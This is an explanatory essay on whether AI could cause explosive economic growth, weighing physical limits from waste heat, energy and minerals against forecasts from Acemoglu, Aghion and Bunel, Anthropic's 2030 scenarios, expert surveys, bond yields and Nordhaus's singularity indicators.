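S is the sunlight Earth absorbs, about 961 watts per square metre of the disc that faces the Sun, and p is the heat from human energy use over the same area, now about 0.16 watts per square metre. k is a physical constant (5.67 × 10^−8), and the 33 degrees are the warming from the natural greenhouse effect. Under the table's assumption of constant energy intensity, energy use and output grow together. The range for a runaway greenhouse, in which the planet can no longer shed heat, is based on climate models cited in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025).

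| Point reached | Energy use, multiple of 2025 | Years at 2% growth | Years at 10% | Years at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat warms Earth by 1°C | 93 | 229 | 48 | 17 |
| Runaway greenhouse | 590 to 1,240 | 322 to 360 | 67 to 75 | 24 to 27 |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 8,400 | 456 | 95 | 34 |
| The Sun's entire output | 18 trillion | 1,542 | 320 | 116 |

The first row probably understates the warming, because Murphy's formula leaves out effects such as the extra water vapour in warmer air. Hein and Rudelle (2020), in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, also conclude that heat limits how large the economy can get, even after the world stops emitting carbon.

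Solar power adds less heat than nuclear power, since the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, but it takes up land. About half of the sunlight reaches the surface, and land covers 29% of the planet. Today's panels convert about 20% of the light, and no device could convert more than about 70%, according to *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential*. If today's panels covered all the land, they would supply about 240 times present energy use, enough for 21 years of 30% annual growth in energy use. Panels at the 70% limit would add five years.

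Gradual gains in efficiency delay the limit on energy use far longer in a slow-growing economy than in a fast-growing one. If output keeps growing 3.1% a year and energy use 1.3%, as in 2025, energy use will take about 700 years to match the sunlight reaching Earth. If output grows 30% a year while energy intensity falls 2% a year, the efficiency gains delay that point by only three years.

The same arithmetic applies to minerals. A deposit that would last 100 years at present use lasts 55 years if use grows 2% a year and 13 years if it grows 30%. At 30% growth, a deposit ten times as large would last only 22 years. Unlike fuels, metals can be recycled, but recycling would meet little of the demand in an economy that doubles every few years. At 30% growth, scrap from equipment made 15 years earlier would cover at most 2% of the current year's needs.

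These ceilings still leave room for enormous growth. At 30% a year, output would increase a thousandfold in about 26 years. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore thought physical laws were very unlikely to prevent explosive growth, although such growth could last only a few decades on Earth. Power stations in space would raise the ceiling, because their waste heat would not reach the ground.

### The Limits to Growth

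The best-known warning about physical limits is *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues wrote for the Club of Rome, a group of business leaders, officials and scientists. Their computer model linked population, farm output, industrial output, non-renewable resources and pollution. Most runs ended in collapse before 2100. Kümmel (2024), in *Entropy and the Limits to Growth*, dates the collapse in the business-as-usual run to around 2030. Larger resource stocks, better technology and strict pollution controls did not prevent collapse, even in combination. The model avoided it only if societies capped industrial output and held births equal to deaths from 1975.

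In the model, delays let the economy grow past what it can sustain before anything slows it down. People born during a boom go on consuming for decades, and pollution does its damage long after factories release it.

Economists attacked *The Limits to Growth* at once, mainly for ignoring improvements in productivity. Abbot and Malani add that simple equations have since done better than the book's complex simulation. Murphy replies that Meadows and colleagues were exploring how such a system behaves rather than predicting dates. He says that comparisons with actual data have found no significant departure from the model runs that end in collapse this century, and have ruled out the most favourable run.

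This agreement is weak evidence so far. The runs that end in collapse first show decades of growth, as almost any model of the period would, and their distinctive prediction is about the next few decades. If minerals were becoming scarcer, however, raw material prices should already be rising. Abbot and Malani report that these prices have been roughly constant for decades, perhaps centuries, while copper use grew 2.9% a year from 1960 to 2018. This is evidence against mineral depletion causing an early collapse, but it has little bearing on whether pollution could cause one.

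### Daly and ecological economics

Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen gave the argument a basis in physics in 1971. Production increases entropy, a measure of disorder, by turning concentrated fuel and ore into scattered waste and lukewarm heat, which people cannot turn back without using more energy. As *Econophysics and the Entropic Foundations of Economics* explains, he accepted that living things can use sunlight to delay this decline, but sunlight is limited too.

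His student Herman Daly, later an economist at the World Bank, built much of the field of ecological economics on this idea. Daly described the economy as one part of a natural world that does not grow. He used the term "throughput" for the flow of materials and energy from nature, through the economy and back to nature as waste, and wanted governments to limit this flow. In his view, a society should use forests and fisheries no faster than they regenerate, use up minerals no faster than it develops renewable substitutes, and pollute no faster than nature can absorb the waste. In his steady-state economy, the number of people and the stock of goods stay roughly constant while knowledge and the quality of life can keep improving.

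Daly also argued that growth can become uneconomic well before it becomes impossible, once the damage from another unit of output exceeds its benefit. GDP cannot show when that happens because it omits most environmental damage. This argument is about whether further growth is worth having, so it does not imply a date at which growth must stop. Entropy does not imply one either, because Earth receives 8,400 times as much energy from the sun as people use, which could reconcentrate a great deal of scattered material if people build the equipment to do it.

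### Whether output can grow on fixed energy

Economists usually reply that GDP measures value, not a quantity of matter or energy. Abbot and Malani give the examples of a taller building, which provides more housing on the same land, and television, which lets a play on one stage entertain millions of people. People can also shift their spending to things that need fewer resources.

Murphy agrees that this works for a while. To test whether it could work forever, he supposes that physical activities make up half the economy when energy use stops rising, and that the economy keeps growing tenfold each century. Physical activities then make up 5% of the economy after 100 years and 0.5% after 200, so food, energy and materials would cost almost nothing compared with people's incomes. Murphy thinks this is absurd, because everybody needs these things and the supply is fixed, so a rich person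 could buy all of them and raise the price. If physical activities can never fall below 25% of the economy, total output can at most double after energy use stops rising.

Murphy's calculation leaves out price changes. The share of income that people spend on physical goods depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between those goods and everything else. The table starts from his economy, which is split evenly between the two, and holds the quantity of physical goods constant while the quantity of everything else rises tenfold each century.

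| Elasticity σ | Output after 100 years | Output after 300 years | Physical goods' share of spending after 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 99.9% |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | 50% |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times | 3% |

With σ at 1, output grows without limit even though all production requires physical goods. With σ below 1, output approaches a ceiling, as in the weak-link models. Murphy's conclusion is correct in that case, but the scarce goods become extremely expensive, rather than nearly free as he argues.

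Energy probably has a σ below 1, at least for some years after a shortage begins, since its share of spending rose when oil prices jumped in the 1970s. Growth on fixed energy then requires getting more and more output from each joule. Abbot and Malani calculate that from 1965 to 2020 world income per person grew 1.73% a year and population 1.54%, while output per unit of energy rose 1.2%. Energy use therefore grew 2.07% a year. If population and energy use both stopped growing and efficiency kept improving at the same pace, income per person could still rise 1.2% a year, and faster if population fell.

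After three centuries at that pace, a joule would produce 36 times as much output as it does today. More efficient machines alone cannot achieve this. Electric motors are already 80 to 90% efficient, and Murphy estimates that LED lamps are within a factor of three of the physical limit. *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* estimates that about two-thirds of the energy people use is wasted. Eliminating all of that waste would triple the useful energy, which is equivalent to 92 years of progress at 1.2% a year. The rest would have to come from products that people value more for the same energy, such as better medicines or films. Physics sets no obvious limit on that, but nobody knows how far it can go.

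Abbot and Malani also model how long growth can last before waste heat stops it. Their estimates range from less than a century to forever, depending mostly on how quickly ideas get harder to find. The range is so wide partly because they fix the growth of output in advance, whereas a real economy would grow more slowly if technology fell short. They also give energy an exponent of only 0.02 in the production function, so their model economy must use about 65% more energy to make up for a 1% shortfall in technology.

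Curtis and Lugauer (2025), in *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, assume that waste heat directly reduces output. In their model, long-run growth falls to the rate at which heat per unit of output declines, 0.4% a year in the main case. Their dates are much less credible, because in the simulations waste heat alone warms Earth by 1 to 2 degrees by 2100, whereas Murphy's formula gives about 0.02 degrees if energy use grows 1.5% a year.

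### Karnofsky's ten thousand years

In *This Can't Go On*, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky argues that the number of atoms within reach limits growth, regardless of energy. He calculates that 2% annual growth for another 8,200 years would make the world economy 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and people could not travel beyond it in that time. Every atom would therefore have to support several economies as large as today's.

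Some readers objected that economic value does not require matter. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky answers with an example that concedes a great deal to them. He imagines a person for whom every second of a year is worth as much as the world's current annual output, and then one such person for every atom in the galaxy. Growth of 2% a year would reach that point after about 9,000 years. Karnofsky gives 9,150 because he used ten times too many seconds in a year. Another 1,200 years at that rate would require each of those lives to become 20 billion times better.

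Karnofsky does not claim to have proved that such growth is impossible. He assumes that 2% growth means 2% more of whatever people value. Official GDP can rise forever without people gaining that much, because statisticians keep updating the prices they use, so his argument is stronger as a limit on well-being than on the published growth rate.

He concludes that growth at the present rate must eventually give way to stagnation, collapse or an explosion that soon reaches the limits. He estimates that an economy could double every year for at most 250 years. This does not make an explosion in this century more likely, since with a limit thousands of years away, growth could continue at 2% for centuries and then fade.

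### Power supply at the start of an acceleration

Electricity is the physical input that AI needs most directly. According to the IEA, data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025, while total world use rose 3%. They accounted for about half of the growth in American demand but only a small share of the worldwide increase. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) forecasts that world demand will grow 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027.

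World electricity use was 28,600 terawatt-hours in 2025. If output grew 30% in a year and electricity use kept pace, power companies would have to supply almost 8,600 more, nearly eleven times the 800 they added in 2025. According to the IEA, countries added a record 800 gigawatts of renewable capacity that year and almost 110 gigawatts of batteries. Solar panels produce little or no power at night and under cloud, so solar generation rose by only 600 terawatt-hours, though that was a record. This was a 29% increase, and if solar's yearly additions kept growing at that rate, they would reach 8,600 terawatt-hours in about ten years.

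AI would not need that much at first. Suppose that one chip with its cooling draws a kilowatt and does the work of 1.6 people, which is Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of the work per chip. Running as many machine workers as there are people employed in the United States, roughly 163 million, would then use about 890 terawatt-hours a year, more than the whole increase in world electricity use in 2025. In their less favourable case, where each worker needs ten times as much computing, the total would be nearly a third of the electricity the world now uses.

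Power supply could therefore hold back the first years of an acceleration even if the machines were ready. A new power station needs a site, permits, equipment and a connection to the grid, and a data centre that depends on it cannot run until all of these are in place. Robots might eventually speed up the building work, but not a public inquiry or a court case over a new power line. A country that approves projects quickly could move ahead of others.

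The time needed to supply electricity limits growth more than its cost does. Even by Erdil and Besiroglu's generous estimate, power for one machine worker costs about $6,000 a year, while an American worker's labour brings in $78,000. AI companies could therefore outbid most factories and households for existing supplies and expand faster than new power stations open, unless governments protected the other customers.

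## Forecasts for the coming decades and ways to test them

Forecasters have to turn the effects of power supply, slow adoption and weak links on economic growth into a number. Most forecasts of what AI will add over the next decade multiply four estimates together. Economists who used the same formula in the same year got answers that differed by a factor of ten.

### Four estimates multiplied together

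The method treats the economy as a collection of tasks, such as drafting a contract or checking stock on a shelf. A forecaster estimates the share of GDP that comes from tasks AI could affect, the share of those that firms will find worth handing to AI, how much AI cuts the labour cost of each, and labour's share of the total cost. Multiplying these four numbers gives the rise in TFP. The method relies on Hulten's theorem, under which cutting the cost of an activity raises economy-wide productivity by about the percentage saved times the activity's share of spending. If insurance paperwork accounts for 1% of GDP and AI makes it 30% cheaper, TFP rises by about 0.3%.

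In 2024 Daron Acemoglu of MIT put the product at 0.66% over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel got 6.8%. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, a web tool from the MIT Stone Center, which Acemoglu helps to run, sets out both calculations. The last column of the table shows what Acemoglu's total would have been if he had used Aghion and Bunel's value for only the input in that row.

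| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's total with this one change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 1.99% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.44% |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.98% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.71% |
| Rise in TFP over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 | |
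| Rise in TFP per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | 10 | |

The forecasts differ most on the share of tasks that AI could affect. Multiplying that share by the fraction of those tasks worth automating gives the share of the economy's work that AI does within ten years, which is 4.6% for Acemoglu and 30% for Aghion and Bunel. They disagree much less about how useful AI is at a task once a firm has adopted it.

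Acemoglu's 23% is probably the weakest of his inputs. It comes from a study of where firms could profitably use computer vision to replace people who inspect things by eye. Much of the cost was in building a system for a single workplace, so automation was rarely profitable in a small bakery. A general chatbot does not have to be rebuilt for each customer, although firms still have to reorganise around it. But Acemoglu points out that experiments have mostly measured savings on tasks that are easy for AI to learn, such as routine writing. When he allowed for harder tasks, his estimate fell to about 0.53%.

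The formula estimates TFP growth, which understates the effect on GDP. In Solow's model, 0.68 points of TFP growth would eventually support about 1.1 points of growth in output per worker. The formula also produces a level effect, with no gain after the ten years, because it omits research and new products. Each input is a guess about AI within the decade, often based on studies of systems that developers have since replaced.

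The formula also cannot produce explosive growth, whatever inputs a forecaster chooses. If AI affected every task, firms used it for all of them and it cut labour costs to nothing, the formula would give a gain of 57%, which is labour's share of the cost, or 4.6% a year for a decade. Forecasters who use this method therefore assume from the start that there will be no lasting acceleration.

### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios for 2030

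The three scenarios that Anthropic published in September 2026, introduced in the first section, start from almost the same multiplication. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind them, divides American workers into two groups. AI directly affects the work of managers, professionals, and sales and office staff, who hold 62% of jobs. It affects everyone else, from electricians to cooks, only indirectly. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so the tasks that people still do limit output.

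| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can affect in 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Fall in the cost of each task done with AI | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share that AI does alone, not alongside a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
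| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, GDP rises much more than TFP because firms respond to AI by buying machines. The capital stock ends 56% larger than it would be without AI, and this adds more to GDP than the improvement in productivity does. The size of the GDP gain depends on how readily savers and foreign investors supply the money. Korinek and colleagues assume that capital rises 3% for every 1% rise in its rental price, a larger increase than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. They argue that much of the new capital would be computing equipment, financed worldwide and built within a year or two. If capital rose only 1% for every 1% rise in its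 rental price, GDP in the extreme scenario would end 21% higher instead of 32%. With unlimited capital at today's price, it would end 43% higher.

The growth rates are logarithmic, so a rate of 15.4% is 16.6% in ordinary terms and doubles output in 4.5 years. This is why Anthropic's doubling time differs from the one in the first section. Growth at that pace would be just enough to win the bet against Benjamin Moll. Anthropic describes growth in the middle scenario as about twice the normal rate. That is right as an average from mid-2026 onwards, but by the end growth is 5.4%, faster than the 4.7% of 1999, at the height of the dot-com boom.

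The extreme scenario is closer to ordinary forecasts than its name suggests. AI does 30% of the work in it, the same share as in Aghion and Bunel's calculation, though the two define the share slightly differently. The scenario reaches that share in about half the time, assumes a larger saving on each task and adds the response of investment.

Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of American work and that people used it for a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. The share of work done with AI would have to double about every nine or ten months to reach the extreme scenario's 30% by January 2030. The substantial scenario needs a doubling every 13 or 14 months, and the modest one about every 28. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, Korinek said that the next year or two will show how fast capabilities, adoption and productivity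 are rising. Measures of AI use at work should distinguish the scenarios sooner than GDP, because the three GDP paths hardly diverge before the end of 2027.

The starting estimates are rough, however. The 14% comes from records of what people use Anthropic's own model, Claude, for at work. The tenth is a judgement based on the Census Bureau surveys described earlier, which count the firms that use AI but don't measure how much of their work they do with it.

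### Omissions, criticisms and the publisher's interest

The scenarios stop at 2030 because they leave out robots that could take over physical work. They also fix the speed of AI progress in advance, so faster research cannot lead to faster automation. Research still speeds up a little, because it receives the same share of GDP as it would without AI and GDP is larger, but even in the extreme scenario this raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. Korinek and colleagues say this effect is probably a lower bound, and that their model cannot produce the research-driven explosions that Korinek and others have studied elsewhere.

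Other omissions make the forecasts too optimistic. The scenarios assume that nobody cuts spending after losing a job, so mass layoffs cannot cause a recession. They also assume that workers who change occupation earn as much as everyone else in the new one from the start. They leave out financial crises and AI-caused catastrophes, and Axios notes that they also leave out political obstacles such as local opposition to data centres.

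Acemoglu, Moll and Christopher Tonetti were among the economists who commented on a draft, though Anthropic did not ask reviewers to endorse the conclusions. Several criticisms remain open. Some reviewers doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. Others thought the modest scenario understates effects already visible in the data, and more than one argued that AI could speed up technological progress more than the model allows. The division of workers into two groups is also crude. Anthropic's web page suggests that a displaced programmer might become an electrician or a nurse, but the paper counts nurses among the cognitive workers whose jobs AI affects.

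Anthropic sells the technology whose effects its economists are estimating, and a forecast of enormous growth helps to justify investment in it. The inputs do not look tilted that way. The paper's starting values for the productivity gain on a task are about a quarter of those estimated from conversations with Claude, and its extreme scenario includes 18% unemployment among cognitive workers, which does not help to promote the technology. The greater risk is in how people repeat the results. According to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in October that American GDP could reach $44 trillion under conditions resembling a singularity, though he called the prospect outlandish. The extreme scenario ends at $44.4 trillion, but the paper assigns it no probability, so it is not evidence that such an outcome is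 likely.

### What economists, AI experts and forecasters expect

A survey can supply the missing probabilities. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and 14 colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 forecasters with excellent records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The questionnaire took about eight hours on average. Respondents forecast the American economy first as they expected it to develop, and then under each of three scenarios for AI in 2030.

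In the slow scenario, AI does half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it does almost all of those that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, shortens years of research to months or days, and controls robots that can work in any home or factory. Economists gave the three scenarios average probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%.

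| Median forecast of annual GDP growth | 2025–29, as expected | 2025–29, rapid AI | 2045–49, as expected | 2045–49, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI company and policy staff | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Forecasters with strong records | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists are more optimistic than official forecasters. Eight of nine other growth forecasts for the late 2020s lie between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the two available for the late 2040s are 1.3% and 1.6%. Economists expect TFP growth of 1.2% a year up to 2030 and 1.5% by 2050, both about 0.4 points above the Congressional Budget Office's projections. If AI accounts for the whole difference, the typical economist's estimate of its contribution is roughly midway between Acemoglu's 0.07 points and Aghion and Bunel's 0.68. No group's median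 forecast came near double-digit growth, even assuming rapid AI progress. In that scenario, the economists' typical 80% range for growth in the late 2040s is 1% to 7%.

In their written explanations, economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption as an obstacle to faster growth, with electrification and personal computers as examples. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* also lists shortages of energy and chips, the years it takes to build power stations and data centres, and pressures unrelated to AI, including an ageing population, lower immigration and trade wars. Some economists thought many people might stop working if AI progressed rapidly, which would reduce GDP. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect AI to bring major scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh these obstacles.

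The economists' median is uncertain because the sample was small and may be unrepresentative. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and about 3% completed the survey. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group of Nobel laureates and other prominent figures. The researchers weighted the answers to match the experience and location of everyone they had invited, which made little difference to the results. But this weighting can't correct for the views of people who did not want to spend eight hours on the survey. Experts who thought fast growth absurd may have been less willing to take part, or more willing.

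The first test of these forecasts will come in early 2030. American GDP grew 2.1% in 2025, and the IMF expects 2.3% for 2026. If the IMF is right, growth would have to be about 2.7% a year from 2027 to 2029 to average 2.5% over 2025 to 2029, and 4.0% a year to match the economists' figure for rapid AI progress.

EconoTimes reports a later result from the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey. In every group the institute questioned, about four in five people expected little about the world to change by the end of 2030. This result adds little to the growth forecasts because the question was not about GDP and the article gives few details.

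### Why people who agree about AI disagree about growth

Economists and AI experts gave nearly the same probability, 61% and 62%, to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, but their forecasts for growth in the 2040s under rapid progress differ by almost two percentage points. The survey's designers tested whether the spread of forecasts comes from uncertainty about AI or about its effects by dividing the variance into a part between scenarios, which would disappear if everyone knew how capable AI would be, and a part that would remain. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes their result that only 5.2% of the variance lies between scenarios.

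A rough calculation from the economists' answers shows why the share is so small. They expect growth up to 2030 to be about 0.9 percentage points faster in the rapid scenario than in the other two combined. With a 14% chance of rapid progress, that gap contributes 0.14 × 0.86 × 0.9², or 0.1, to the variance. But their combined forecasts give a 10% chance of growth below 0.7% and a 10% chance of growth above 4.6%, which implies a total variance of about 2.2. Even if these economists had known how good AI would be in 2030, they would have been almost as unsure about growth.

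Cunningham argued the opposite in 2025, that forecasters disagree about AI and mostly agree about the economics. Both conclusions can be right, because they rest on different evidence. He compared published forecasts, in which each forecaster chose how capable to make AI, so someone modelling chatbots as office tools got a lower forecast than someone modelling machines that replace all workers. Karger and his colleagues gave everybody the same scenarios. The small variance between scenarios may also mean that some economists did not fully picture an economy in which robots can do nearly any job.

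The wording of the scenarios may also explain these forecasts. An ability counted as achieved once AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Under full automation, machines that only match the cost of workers add almost no growth, and their cost has to fall by more than 90% before growth reaches 30%. An economist could therefore fully accept the rapid scenario and still forecast ordinary growth for some years. This explanation is weaker for the forecast of 3.5% growth in the late 2040s, since the machines would have had twenty years to get cheaper.

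Evidence from ordinary Americans also suggests that people's forecasts of economic growth do not reflect what they expect AI to do. In August 2026 Korinek and colleagues commissioned a poll of 10,980 adults that did not ask about GDP. It asked which tasks AI will be able to do, how much people will use it, how much time it will save, whether it will work alone and how long displaced workers will need to find a new kind of job. The median respondent expected AI to match professionals at six of eight tasks by 2030, from business emails to running a small online company. When Korinek and colleagues put each person's answers into their model, the median result was growth of 5.3% by 2030, with GDP 8.6% higher than without AI. When Karger's team asked members of the public directly about GDP, they forecast growth of 2.4%.

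The polls covered different people and dates, and the lower figure is a five-year average while the higher one is for the final year. Only 3,259 respondents answered all five questions used in the calculation. Still, these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Either the model overstates how much AI progress raises growth, or people underestimate the growth that their own expectations imply.

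### Interest rates as a forecast

Investors lose money when they misjudge the future, so market prices are a useful check on surveys. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed using long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates to test whether markets expect AI to transform the economy. Halperin also worked on Karger's survey and on the model in which growth starts to accelerate once AI does 13% of tasks.

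The test uses the saving equation from the section on full automation, in which consumption grows at (r − ρ)/θ. Solving for the interest rate gives

r = ρ + θg

where g is the growth of consumption per person. People who expect to be much richer soon would rather spend now than save, so borrowers must offer them more. The prospect of human extinction has the same effect, because saving for a future one may not live to see is pointless, and an annual risk of 2% adds about two points to r. The test therefore cannot tell whether investors expect abundance or disaster, but a strong belief in either should raise rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also found that real rates have tended to be higher in countries and periods where faster growth followed.

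Thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded about 2.5% a year above inflation in late 2025. That is close to what the equation gives for ordinary growth, with θ at 1 and ρ at 1%. The table shows how the yield on a thirty-year bond should change if investors think consumption growth might jump from 2% to a higher rate in 15 years.

| Chance that investors give the jump | Yield if growth jumps to 10% | Yield if growth jumps to 30% |
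|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 4.4% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 7.0% | 17.0% |

Bond yields barely respond to a small chance of very fast growth. A bond pays a fixed amount, which would matter little to people who had become enormously rich, so its price mostly reflects futures in which people are not that rich. Yields near 2.5% are good evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth by the early 2040s, but they are almost no evidence of whether investors put its probability at 1% or 10%. The small difference in yield between those two cases would also be impossible to separate from the other things that move interest rates. The same bonds paid slightly less than inflation at the end of 2021, and their yields rose by about three percentage points after central banks began fighting inflation.

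Some critics doubt that bond investors have considered the question at all. Few investors plan 30 years ahead, and those who expect a transformation cannot easily profit from it, since a bet against bonds pays off only when other investors come to agree. Others object that the equation describes a single typical household. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, total labour income is almost the same as it would be without AI, and all the extra output goes to the owners of capital. Workers who foresee that have good reason to save more, which pushes interest rates down.

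Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined US bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024 and found that long-term yields fell. If investors had taken the releases as a sign of faster growth or greater danger, yields should have risen. Investors may have come to see extreme outcomes as less likely, or they may have expected most households not to share in the gains. However, the finding rests on only a few releases, and many other things move bond prices in the same weeks.

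The equation also implies that growth of 15% would bring a real interest rate of about 16% under the table's assumptions, but the return on capital in the extreme scenario rises only from 6.5% to 8.3%. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't link growth to the return people demand. They plan to add this link, which could raise the return substantially. If savers demanded a much higher return, firms would buy fewer machines and the 32% gain in GDP would probably shrink.

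### Nordhaus's indicators of an approaching singularity

William Nordhaus, whose measurements of light appear earlier, devised tests that use national statistics to check whether computing is leading the economy towards a singularity. He first published them in 2015 and revised them for a journal in 2021. In his model, the outcome depends on how easily computing can replace other inputs. If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, computing takes a growing share of spending as it gets cheaper, so the fastest-improving part of the economy comes to make up most of it and overall growth speeds up. If the elasticity is below 1, computing's share shrinks, as in the example of chain-weighting.

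An approaching singularity should appear in several economic measures before GDP takes off. Nordhaus found no sign of it in most of them. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock had moved in the predicted direction, but so slowly that any threshold was about a century or more away.

| Indicator | If a singularity were approaching | Recent value |
|---|---|---|
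| TFP growth | Accelerates | 1.0% a year in 2025, compared with 1.1% in 1990–2003 |
| Growth in output per hour | Accelerates | 1.9% a year in 2025, compared with 2.8% in 1995–2007 |
| Computers' share of income | Rises | 3.0% in 2024, down from 4.3% in the late 1990s |
| Labour share | Falls towards zero | 53% in the second quarter of 2026, a record low |

Karger's team gave its respondents the first two recent values as baselines, and Jones and Tonetti calculated the computer share. Both productivity figures are above the average since 2007 but below the rates of the 1990s boom. The computer share predates much of the recent spending on AI chips. A sustained rise in that share would weaken the weak-link economists' case for slow growth.

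The labour share, which Axios reports, is the only indicator pointing towards a singularity. Economists in the survey expected it to fall from 55.5% in 2025 to 54.3% in 2030, or to 52% if AI progressed rapidly. If their figures and the 53% measure the same thing, the share has already fallen below the 54.3% they expected for 2030. They may not, because statisticians calculate the labour share in several ways, and Korinek and colleagues start theirs at 60%, so only changes within one series are informative. The American share was also falling long before people used chatbots. In the substantial scenario it drops four points in four years, almost as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980.

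The labour share can fall without growth speeding up, because firms can replace workers with machines that are barely cheaper. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so" automation. It moves income from workers to the owners of machines and adds little to output. In one variation by Korinek and colleagues, AI lifts GDP by 7.2% by 2030 while total labour income falls. Economists could treat a falling labour share as a sign of acceleration only if TFP growth also rose, for long enough to rule out a temporary boom like that of the late 1990s.
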